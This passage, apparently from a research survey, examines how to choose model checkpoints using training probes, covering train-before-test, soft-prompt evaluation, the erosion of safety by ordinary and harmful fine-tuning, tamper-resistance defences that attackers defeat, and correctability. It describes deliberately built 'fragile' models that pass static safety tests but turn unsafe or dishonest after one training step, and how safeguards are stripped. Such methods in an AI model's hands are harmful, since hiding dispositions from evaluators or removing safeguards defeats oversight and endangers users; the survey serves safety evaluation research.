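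Nguyen and colleagues' averages are higher for the new method than for the last checkpoint in 24 cases, lower in 10, and tied in two. The mean gain is about 1.2 points. This is more encouraging than the results from supervised fine-tuning, but most of the gain comes from two of the four tests. One is a high school competition with only 50 problems, so each problem is worth 2 points. The other is MATH-500, which they also used to choose what share of uncertain questions to keep, and that could have made the method look better there. On the remaining two tests, the mean gain is about 0.2 points.

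### What a training probe has to beat

A training probe is one more way of choosing a checkpoint, so it should face the same comparison:

gain from the probe = result for the checkpoint it favours − result for the last checkpoint.

The probe would have to beat the simple rule of keeping the last checkpoint, which itself beat validation loss in both mathematics and common sense. The evaluator should also choose the checkpoint before the final test and use new prompts for that test, because choosing and testing on the same prompts would make the probe look better than it is.

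In alignment, the last checkpoint can be easy to beat. For the models trained on insecure code, an ordinary alignment test would be enough to find a better checkpoint. A probe should therefore also beat the best static test available for the same money. The money for dozens of training runs would buy many extra test prompts, and in Chang and colleagues' experiments, extra validation data alone added 0.3 to 0.9 points when choosing by correct answers.

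If a developer is going to release a model's weights unchanged, the comparison should use those weights, and it's hard to see why a probe would do better than a good static test. A probe has a better chance of outperforming the static test if the developer plans to train the model further, because the comparison should then come after that training.

Showing a gain may also take many training runs. Even with 60 runs, Chang and colleagues could not tell whether choosing a checkpoint by correct answers was a third of a point better or a third of a point worse than keeping the last one.

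## The case for giving every model the same training before the test

Testing models as they stand is harder to defend when their developers have prepared them differently. One model may have been trained on thousands of questions like those on a test, and another on hardly any. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". Unlike training on the test's own questions, it isn't cheating. For example, a developer might add questions and answers to the pretraining data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers share.

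Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably detect or prevent this, so they propose giving every model the same practice. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. Afterwards, the organizers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

### Creating an advantage and removing it

Newer models' lead over older ones disappeared once all of them had trained for the tests. To check whether practice could have caused the lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to recreate it by training some of the older models on practice material and comparing them with older models without this training. At equal pretraining compute, the practised models scored 8.6 points higher on general knowledge and 22.3 points higher on school mathematics, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After both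 groups had trained on the material, the difference was 0.6 points on each test.

Much of the advantage seems to come from familiarity with the multiple-choice format. On two other tests, researchers usually check which answer a model assigns the highest probability, without listing the options in the question. Newer and older models scored about the same on these. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points, and training every model on multiple-choice questions cut this lead to about 1 point. When they instead removed the list of options from the general knowledge test, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to 1 without any training. A better test format can therefore sometimes replace equal training, with almost no extra work.

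Equal training also doesn't guarantee equal preparation. If one model has already trained on 10,000 practice questions and another on none, giving each 1,000 more may not close the gap. The method relies on practice eventually ceasing to help, and on every model getting enough to reach that point. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore used large doses of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, three times each. The fine-tuning took about 10,000 GPU hours, compared with 400 for the testing.

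### Train-before-test

Zhang and colleagues extended the method to 24 benchmarks and named it train-before-test. They also publish a leaderboard, LM-Harmony, where they liken testing models without equal training to giving an exam to a weak student who crammed and a stronger one who didn't prepare.

Zhang and colleagues used 61 models from six families, with between 70 million and 14 billion weights. Some were base models, which have only had pretraining, and others were instruction-tuned, which means they had also been trained to follow requests. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine, mostly with multiple-choice questions. For each model and benchmark, they trained a LoRA adapter of rank 8 on up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's training set, for up to five passes, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.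 They then tested each one on separate questions.

They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would now rank the models in the same order. Kendall's tau measures this by looking at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models P, Q, R, S and another ranks them Q, P, R, S. The rankings match on five of the six pairs and differ only on P and Q, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

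The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 when Zhang and colleagues tested the models directly and 0.76 when they trained the models first. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks, which one might expect to agree anyway, went from 0.55 to 0.84. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, without training, raised the overall average only to 0.61.

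Zhang and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 24 scores that captures the most variation between models. This single factor explained 70% of the variance in direct testing and 86% after training. They interpret it as the model's potential and suggest that the other factors in direct testing may partly reflect practice at particular tasks.

The factor rises with the amount of computing used in pretraining, which limits how far the result applies to choosing a checkpoint. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, train-before-test raised tau only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still ranked roughly 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. Tau rose from 0.15 to 0.43 for models with 9 to 10 billion weights and barely changed for those with 1 to 2 billion. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement among models of similar size, because size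 accounts for much of the difference between models, but checkpoints from one training run are all the same size. Train-before-test may be much better at telling a small model from a large one than at separating close candidates.

Training is also not always necessary to predict the result. For base models, the ranking by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after it. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning reveals a real property of the models. It also means that a static score that takes little compute largely predicted the later rankings. For instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51, so equal training can add more information about them.

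Some evidence suggests that the method can matter when choosing between checkpoints of the same model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* compares two checkpoints of a model with a billion weights, taken after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction tuning, the later one did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, so a developer who kept the last checkpoint by default would have started from the worse one.

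### How standard was the training?

The models in train-before-test got the same data but not exactly the same dose of training. Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each model on each benchmark, the highest five times the lowest, and kept the learning rate and checkpoint that did best on separate validation questions. They trained instruction-tuned models both with and without the usual chat formatting and kept the better version. If training didn't improve a model, they reported its score from before the training.

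These choices suit a study of potential, since a learning rate that is bad for one model would make its potential look too low. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had a similar problem when several models got worse after fine-tuning, so they retrained those models at a lower learning rate.

The choice of learning rate probably didn't produce the main result. In the 2025 version of the study, Zhang and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, and the average tau still rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Agreement improved for 95% of the pairs of benchmarks. But they still chose the checkpoint and chat formatting separately for each model, so we can't tell from this how well a completely fixed dose would work.

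The choice of learning rate could matter more in alignment. Suppose a model's aligned rate is 95% after training at one learning rate and 70% after training at another. Reporting the 95% is reasonable for showing what a careful developer could achieve, but it would be misleading about what might happen when a customer fine-tunes the model without checking.

The choice of benchmarks also favoured cases where training works. Zhang and colleagues began with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples. They dropped seven that required models to write answers, because these were expensive to run and too hard for the smallest models. They dropped five more because over 20% of the models, mostly very small ones, didn't improve after fine-tuning, and another because its ranking ran opposite to almost all the others. These choices are defensible for comparing abilities, but in an alignment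 test, a model that doesn't improve with training may be the one evaluators most need to know about. Dropping the test or reporting the model's score from before training would hide the lack of improvement.

### Lighter doses

Many newer benchmarks don't come with training data, and the choice of substitute data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its score on one test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

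Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question for about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which teaches it the format. It then trains for 300 steps on the test questions, without the answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and the training rewards those that give the most common answer. When Wang and Heckel used a different starting question, the final score changed by less than a point. They also trained models on half of a test and found that they did about equally well on the other half, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

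The rankings on two mathematics benchmarks became much more alike, with their correlation rising from 0.58 to 0.91 (a different measure from tau). The method also made reasoning training look less effective. Several fine-tuned versions of one model scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model in their developers' papers. The gap nearly disappeared when Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same preparation, though one model, which had learned from the answers of a much stronger one, kept its lead. Some of the original gap could come from differences in testing between the papers, but the result suggests that much of the fine-tuning had made the models more familiar with the task rather than better at reasoning.

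The short first stage can be essential. One model that skipped it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time on a test of medical diagnosis. It earned the reward because its answers almost always agreed with one another, but only 25% of them were right.

*Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller dose. A soft prompt is a set of trainable vectors placed in front of the model's input, where written instructions would normally go. The researchers train ten of these vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples. This is a borderline case of a training probe, because the evaluator trains the vectors but leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

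In a blog post of the same name, Erkan explains that the dose is deliberately small so that it teaches the format of the test but not its content. A model might correctly answer that the capital of Germany is Berlin but get no credit because it writes a full sentence where the test expects one word. To check that the dose teaches only format, the team scored knowledge and format separately. The share of answers in the right format rose to between 90% and 100%, while the share correct in any format stayed flat. Across seven models and seven datasets, base models' scores with soft prompts also predicted their ranking after full post-training better than their scores with ordinary prompting did.

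| Study | Dose | What changes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | About 100,000 or 600,000 examples, three times each | All the weights | 10,000 GPU hours of training, 400 of testing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 50,000 examples, up to five times each | A LoRA adapter | 1,464 fine-tuned models, each chosen from several runs |
| Wang and Heckel | One labelled question, then 300 steps without labels | The weights | 6.6 times a direct test on one benchmark, against 32 times for supervised fine-tuning |
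| Erkan and colleagues | About 640 examples, 80 steps | Ten added vectors | About 1.5 minutes for a model with 7 billion weights |

### Why these methods score the level

All of these methods rank models by their performance after the added training, not by how much they changed. Ranking by change would favour the models with the least earlier training on the task, such as the older ones in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study. Equal training is supposed to remove the effect of those earlier differences.

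Scoring each model's level after training, rather than its gain, also avoids subtracting one noisy score from another, which tends to make a measure less reliable. A model that starts near the top isn't penalized for having little room to improve, and ranking the models doesn't require a sham dose. The training run still adds some randomness, though, and any errors in the test remain.

The drawback is that the score after the dose doesn't show how much the dose changed it. A model that ends at 90% may have started there or at 40%. The difference matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know whether later training will damage or fix the model, but not to one who will train the model anyway and wants the best result afterward.

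### Does the argument work for alignment?

Train-before-test didn't cover alignment, but some of the argument applies there too. A base model can fail a safety test because it doesn't answer in the expected form. A developer who has trained a model on prompts like those in a popular safety test may get a score that overstates how safe the model is elsewhere.

However, equal training removes differences between models whether or not they are worth measuring. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately trained a 22-point advantage into some models, then removed nearly all of it by giving every model the same training. That is useful in a mathematics test, where the advantage may only reflect familiarity with mathematics problems. But in an alignment test, the evaluator often wants to see the effect of earlier training. If one developer has taught a model to admit its mistakes and another hasn't,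 training both models to do so just before the test will hide the difference.

The rankings in train-before-test are consistent with this worry. When Zhang and colleagues ordered the models by the main factor in their scores, 13 of the 24 instruction-tuned models ranked directly next to the base model they were made from. Instruction tuning greatly changes how a model behaves, but after equal training it often made little difference to the ranking. These scores measured ability, so they don't prove that differences in alignment would disappear in the same way.

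Even a light dose of training might erase a disposition, and whether it does probably depends on what the dose teaches. A forum post, *soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance*, describes a test in which training only a soft prompt to predict ordinary text undid a small chat model's fine-tuning. But *Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023) used soft prompts to measure social biases in two families of models, and found that the biases were generally consistent across tuning datasets.

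A second problem is that training on a safety test may teach a model only how to pass that test. A good mathematics score after a short dose is informative because a model can't solve new problems unless it already had most of the ability. But nearly any capable model can produce a polite refusal or an honest-sounding answer, so doing so after practising on similar prompts doesn't show whether it will in other situations. Erkan and colleagues could score knowledge separately from format, but there is no equally simple way to separate being aligned from having learned what an aligned answer looks like. The evaluator could at least test on different kinds of situations from those in the dose. New prompts in the same style would not be enough, since practice with a format can carry over to other tests that use it.

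Training on the test could also push every model close to the maximum score. Suppose five checkpoints all have aligned rates between 97% and 99% afterwards. With 400 independent answers, chance typically moves a score of 98% by about 0.7 points, so the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

It may be better to change the test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* has models continue a piece of text instead of answering a question, so the same test works for base and instruction-tuned models without adapting either. This is meant to avoid mistaking a model's familiarity with the format for its disposition. The experiments with multiple-choice questions suggest this kind of change can be very effective.

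Equal training is more convincing for two other purposes, choosing a starting model and testing for dangerous abilities. If a developer will give whichever model it picks the same alignment training, a small version of that training is a sensible preview, and it does no harm to erase differences that the full training would erase anyway. In tests for dangerous abilities, the evaluator wants to know what a model could do rather than what it tends to do. According to the forum post, it would be hard for a model to hide an ability from a soft prompt trained to bring it out.

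An evaluator could also try to teach only the format, using harmless examples with no alignment content. But even this may not be neutral, since one step of training on ordinary instructions undid most of the safe behaviour of Bakman and colleagues' fragile model. If the training meant to prepare the models equally also weakens their alignment, the test can end up measuring how well that alignment survives training.

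## The case for preferring models that further training changes little

If a round of training weakens one model's alignment but not another's, the difference spoils a test meant to compare their potential. But it may be the most important result for someone deciding which model to release.

Models usually get more training after release, and some systems now adjust their weights while in use. Suppose a model answers 98% of harmful requests safely, but only 80% after a hospital fine-tunes it to write discharge summaries. The original score then overstates how safe the hospital's model is. On this view, evaluators should give every candidate a dose that resembles the training it is likely to get later and prefer the one that changes least. The dose could be ordinary data, to imitate fine-tuning by customers, or harmful data, to imitate attempts to remove the safeguards.

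### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety

The worry that customers could weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, even on harmless data, goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model for one pass through Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. A judge then rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Training on other harmless datasets raised the share by about 12 to 19 percentage points.

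Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally damaged safety more. More passes through the data did not always increase the damage, perhaps because the overtrained models also got worse at giving harmful answers. Mixing 250 to 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to about 20%, which was still nearly four times its rate before the further training.

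Newer models have the same problem. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of them on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, another collection of harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for a Qwen model and from 3.2% to 9.8% for a Llama model.

They also measured each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly training on that example would move the weights. Training on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients raised the Qwen model's rate to 18.4%, while training on 3,000 from the middle of the range raised it only to 5.8%. The examples with large gradients were often questions that called for a very short answer, where the aligned model would normally have written a long one. All three doses had the same source dataset, number of examples and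 settings, so a description of a dose also has to include which examples it used.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Safeguards are harder to protect against deliberate removal, especially in open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Several research groups have tried to build resistance into the model before release. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) presented one such method, TAR, and reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards even with hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

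In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warned against relying on such methods yet. They retested TAR and one other defence and found that the original conclusions no longer held when they changed the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule or the data. They advised researchers to limit their claims to specific, well-tested threats.

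Much of the difficulty was that every group tested its defence differently. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions with added defences. They used nine kinds of tampering, some harmful and some only ordinary fine-tuning. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that most damaged safety without lowering the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. A judge scored responses to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer).

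Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the worst scores were all between 0.86 and 0.90, so these models were almost equally vulnerable. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings for each model, so the dose was not fixed. This is a fair way to imitate an attacker, who can run the same search, but it is weaker evidence of which model would best survive a routine update.

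The comparison also shows that a harmfulness score can mix how often a model refuses with how good its answers are. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were somewhat less harmful than their base versions. Instruction-tuned Llama 3 models scored as more harmful than their base versions even though they refused about as often, apparently because they wrote better answers.

The defences mostly failed. One of them, CRL, helped against ordinary fine-tuning, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26, but under deliberate attacks the defended and undefended models both averaged 0.85. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it also reduced the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to about 0.18.

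A probe that uses only a small dose of training can make a defence look much better than it is. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened attack that used at most 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. On one Qwen3 model, Booster cut the score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score after the full attack was still at least 0.82.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, studied the size of the dose directly. They applied six defences to each of four models and trained them all on the same harmful data at three learning rates, testing each of the 72 runs at 21 points. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same scale of 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

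The one notable exception was a defence called VAA, which kept a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model was much less capable from the start. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they point out that even this defence might fail under a longer attack. They recommend reporting a curve that covers many amounts of training, along with the model's general ability and the results for an undefended model given the same training.

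Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so an attacker has less to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, and a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls it the biggest advance so far. According to the post, ordinary refusal training fails within a few steps of harmful fine-tuning. Filtering seems best suited to dangerous knowledge, though. It's less clear what a developer would remove to stop a model from learning to lie.

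*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously test what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards.

### Why two models with the same answers can react differently

All of this evidence comes from testing models after further training. Bakman and colleagues proved that no test based only on a model's answers before an update, however thorough, can guarantee how the model will behave afterwards.

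They begin with two definitions. Let O be a set of unwanted pairs, each consisting of a question x and an answer y that the model should not give, such as a request for help building a bomb and a set of working instructions. A model f is statically aligned if

f(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O.

Now let V be the data for an update. One step of training changes the weights θ to

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V),

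where L is the loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data, ∇L is its gradient, and α is the step size. The model has post-update alignment with respect to V if it still gives none of the unwanted answers after this step, whatever the step size. Bakman and colleagues argue that a very large step might make a model less useful but should not teach it to do things it previously avoided. They consider this a minimal requirement, since a model that fails after one step can hardly be expected to survive a thousand.

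The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same answers. Suppose that part of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁).

The network with the matrices on the left and the one with the matrices on the right give the same answer to every question. But training adjusts each network's two matrices separately, and the gradient for each matrix depends on the value of the other, so the same training step can change the two networks very differently.

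This happens even with single numbers in place of matrices. Suppose network P has W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 1, while network Q has W₁ = 10 and W₂ = 0.1. Both multiply their input by 1. Each network then trains for one step on a single example, with input 1 and correct output 2, using squared error and a step size of 0.1. In network P, both numbers rise to 1.1, so the network now multiplies its input by 1.21. In network Q, W₁ rises only from 10 to 10.01, but W₂ rises from 0.1 to 1.1, so the network now multiplies its input by about 11.

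With full matrices, someone choosing A can control what the network learns as well as how much. Bakman and colleagues show that for any unwanted pair and almost any update data, some choice of A makes the network give the unwanted answer after one step. Their proof covers an update to two linear layers at the end of a network, trained with squared error, and they expect it to extend to other losses. They also prove that the number of unwanted answers a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters.

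The theorem shows that fragile networks exist and that asking questions can't rule them out, but not that they are common. It also leaves open the possibility that an evaluator might learn something by examining the weights or training a copy.

### One step of harmless training

To test whether this could happen in real language models, Bakman and colleagues used adversarial training to produce two fragile models, the Llama model mentioned earlier, with 3 billion weights, and a Mistral model with 7 billion. The table shows the percentage of safe answers before and after a single training step on different kinds of harmless data. The models were tested on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that none of them had seen in training.

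| Model | Before the step | After Alpaca | After other Alpaca examples | After Dolly | After school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Choosing between the Mistral models with a static test would have meant picking the fragile one, which scored almost 10 points higher. One step on Alpaca was enough to reveal the problem, but after one step on mathematics the fragile model still looked better than the ordinary one. A training probe that uses the wrong data can therefore miss the same problem as a static test.

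The right data also depends on the behaviour. Bakman and colleagues built other versions to become dishonest or to reveal private information. After a step on Alpaca, the dishonest Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2%. After a step on Dolly, it was still 52.6%, even though Dolly had made the unsafe Llama model fail. An evaluator would need several doses, and good results on all of them would still be weak evidence about how a model responds to kinds of data they left out.

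The effect also depended on the size of the step. Bakman and colleagues could not produce it with steps a tenth as large. The models from those attempts either did badly on the static tests or changed little after the update.

Bakman and colleagues also don't claim that ordinary training produces fragile models like these, although they think milder forms of the problem could arise naturally. Unlike the networks in the proof, the real fragile models don't have exactly the same outputs as the ordinary ones, so a large enough static test might tell them apart. But someone who knew the test questions could train the fragile model to pass those too.

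The ordinary models barely changed after one step, while a full pass through similar data did serious damage in the 2023 experiments. A single step is good for catching extreme failures but is probably too small a dose to rank ordinary checkpoints.

### Elasticity

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes several reasons researchers have suggested for why harmless training can weaken alignment. Alignment may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. Some harmless data may have features that override alignment. The most general explanation is elasticity, a tendency to return to the behaviour learned in pretraining.

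Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, derive elasticity from the amount of data in each stage of training. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, so they use compression to measure how well a model fits a dataset. Their theorem concerns what happens when a little new data disturbs a model that already fits a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset. Roughly,

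loss of fit to the alignment data / loss of fit to the pretraining data ≈ size of the pretraining data / size of the alignment data.

If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, further training would worsen the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. Their theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model learned from all the data together, whereas developers train in stages.

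Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, which they call resistance, is that a pretrained model resists alignment, not that an aligned model resists losing it. They fine-tuned three base models on three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers generated by later ones, and vice versa. Training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when they trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers, which they take to mean that undoing alignment is easier than adding it. However, some of the differences were tiny, and the loss may have been lower simply because the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

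The second prediction, rebound, is more relevant to choosing a model. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was rapid at first and then slowed. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in checkpoints from later in pretraining.

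If this holds generally, static scores could be misleading about resistance to further training, because the model that does best before the dose would do worst after it. But these experiments used small models and data that directly opposed the earlier training. They don't establish that the best-aligned of several finished models will lose the most alignment when a customer trains it on discharge summaries.

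Bach and colleagues found some support for elasticity with harmless data. The examples with large gradients, which did the most damage to safety, also left the models closer to their pretrained versions than the other examples did. The evidence from the direction of the weight changes was weaker and differed between the two models.

### A pull in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without giving pretraining a special role. In supervised fine-tuning, each step makes the answers in the training data more likely and the model's current answers less likely. Huang and colleagues call the effect of the first change on alignment the driving force, and the effect of the second the rebound force. If S is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, then

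change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force).

In a simplified case,

rebound force = (1 − S) × N₋ − S × N₊.

N₊ measures how narrow the model's aligned answers are, and N₋ does the same for its misaligned answers. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers of that kind. If a model has two ways of refusing and uses one of them 90% of the time, N₊ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If another has ten equally likely ways of refusing, N₊ is 0.10. With S at 0.9 and N₋ at 0.5, the rebound force is about −0.69 for the first model and −0.04 for the second, so the model with more varied refusals should be much more stable.

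Huang and colleagues tested this by training base models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. They then trained the models on unsafe answers or on Alpaca. Models first trained on narrower data lost safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety and even when the second stage used only Alpaca.

This is some of the best evidence that resistance is worth measuring. Bakman and colleagues trained their models to fail after an update. Nobody had done that to these models, yet those with the same score could still differ in how quickly they deteriorated. Developers could also use the result by making their alignment data more varied. But the fixed template was an extreme case, and finished models from large companies may differ less in this respect.

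The formula also predicts that misaligned models will rebound. With S at 0.1 and both N₊ and N₋ at 0.5, the rebound force is +0.40, toward alignment. In the experiments, models that had learned broadly bad behaviour lost most of it after a few steps on harmless data.

Huang and colleagues differ from the elasticity account mainly in finding that safety training leaves a trace after a model's behaviour has rebounded. They gave models safety training, reversed it until the models behaved as they had at the start, and then measured the probability the models assigned to the original safety data. In one run with a small Gemma model, the typical probability of each token was about 25% before any safety training and about 35% after 1,024 steps of safety training followed by the reversal. Models that had received more safety training also relearned it faster. A pull toward pretraining can't explain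 these lasting differences by itself, though Huang and colleagues consider them compatible with elasticity.

The paper presents its experiments as consistent with the theory, not as direct measurements of the two forces, which would be impractical in models of this size. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning with limited data, so it may not apply to reinforcement learning.

### Resistance also protects faults

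One objection is that resistance to further training can also preserve a model's faults. If a developer discovers after release that a model flatters its users, this resistance would make the flattery harder to remove. Huang and colleagues' formula suggests that the same property could protect both good and bad behaviour, because varied misaligned answers would weaken the pull back toward alignment just as varied refusals weaken the pull away from it.

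Some learned faults outlast harmless training. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model trained on a narrow set of images gave a description unrelated to the picture it was shown, and a judge gave that answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless data, the model gave a judgmental, stereotyped description instead, which scored 55.

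Defenders of resistance can reply that they want models to resist only harmful training. The safeguards that Zloczower and colleagues tested aim to make harmful training ineffective, or to make it ruin the model's general abilities, and neither aim requires blocking corrections. But the main tests of these safeguards measure how harmful and capable a model is after tampering, not whether its developer could still correct it, so it is unclear how selective the safeguards are.

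A second objection is that a resistance score can favor a model that was less safe to begin with. Suppose model A falls from 98% safe answers to 90% after a dose of ordinary instructions, while model B falls from 80% to 79%. Model B is more resistant, but the hospital would be better off with model A. The argument that people will use the updated model supports choosing by the level of safety after the dose. Resistance itself matters mainly when later training is likely to be longer than the dose, because model A might then keep falling until it is worse than model B. Testing several dose sizes would help show whether that happens.

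How much resistance matters also depends on who will do the later training. A company that keeps its weights private can test the model again after each update, so it may care more about being able to correct mistakes than about resistance. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it after release, which makes resistance more valuable, but no current safeguard reliably stops a determined attacker. For now, the more realistic use of a resistance probe is to find models that customers are less likely to damage by accident.

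## The case for preferring models that corrective training changes easily

Alignment tests miss problems, as OpenAI found when its employees began using its model for long tasks. If developers will keep finding faults after testing, they may do best to choose the model that is easiest to fix. On this view, the best checkpoint is the one that corrective training improves the most, the fastest and across the widest range of situations.

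There is some reason to expect checkpoints to differ in this way. *An Emergent Mirage* points out that neural networks tend to lose plasticity, the ability to adapt to new information, as they train on one thing after another. It warns that corrective training may stop working if a model loses too much. The model whose extra pretraining made it do worse after instruction tuning may have had a similar problem, though that tuning wasn't meant to correct its alignment.

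### Measuring correctability

Evaluators can measure correctability by the response score after a fixed corrective dose, or by the smallest dose that raises the aligned rate to a chosen criterion. The two measures can rank checkpoints differently. Suppose that checkpoints P and Q both start with an aligned rate of 70%, and that a sham dose changes neither rate.

| Steps of corrective training | P | Q |
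|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 88% | 78% |
| 20 | 90% | 88% |
| 40 | 91% | 97% |

P improves more in 10 steps and Q improves more in 40. P needs a smaller dose than Q to meet a criterion of 85%, but it never meets one of 95%. An evaluator should therefore report results for several doses. The evaluator also needs test prompts that don't resemble the corrective data, to find out how broadly the correction works.

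Choosing which fault to correct is harder, because the developer wants to prepare for faults that nobody has found yet. The developer could plant a fault in every candidate, for example by training them all on insecure code, and then repair it. But suppose the planted fault lowers P's aligned rate from 95% to 60% and Q's from 95% to 85%, and the repair brings both back to 95%. P then improves by 35 points and Q by 10, only because P was easier to damage. Using faults that the candidates already have avoids this problem, but a checkpoint with an aligned rate of 98% has only 2 points to gain. With either method, a model that is easy to correct in one respect may not be easy to correct in another.

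### A probe using preference optimization

Preference optimization is a natural choice for a corrective dose because developers can often tell which of two answers is better even when they don't have an ideal answer for the model to copy. Some evidence also suggests that it works well. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six training methods for restoring safety to models they had deliberately misaligned. Direct preference optimization (DPO) was generally the best at repairing a Llama model, although it also lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability.

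Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method. For one prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))]).

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to the same answer.
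- The part in square brackets measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer, compared with the reference.
- β sets how strongly training holds the model close to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

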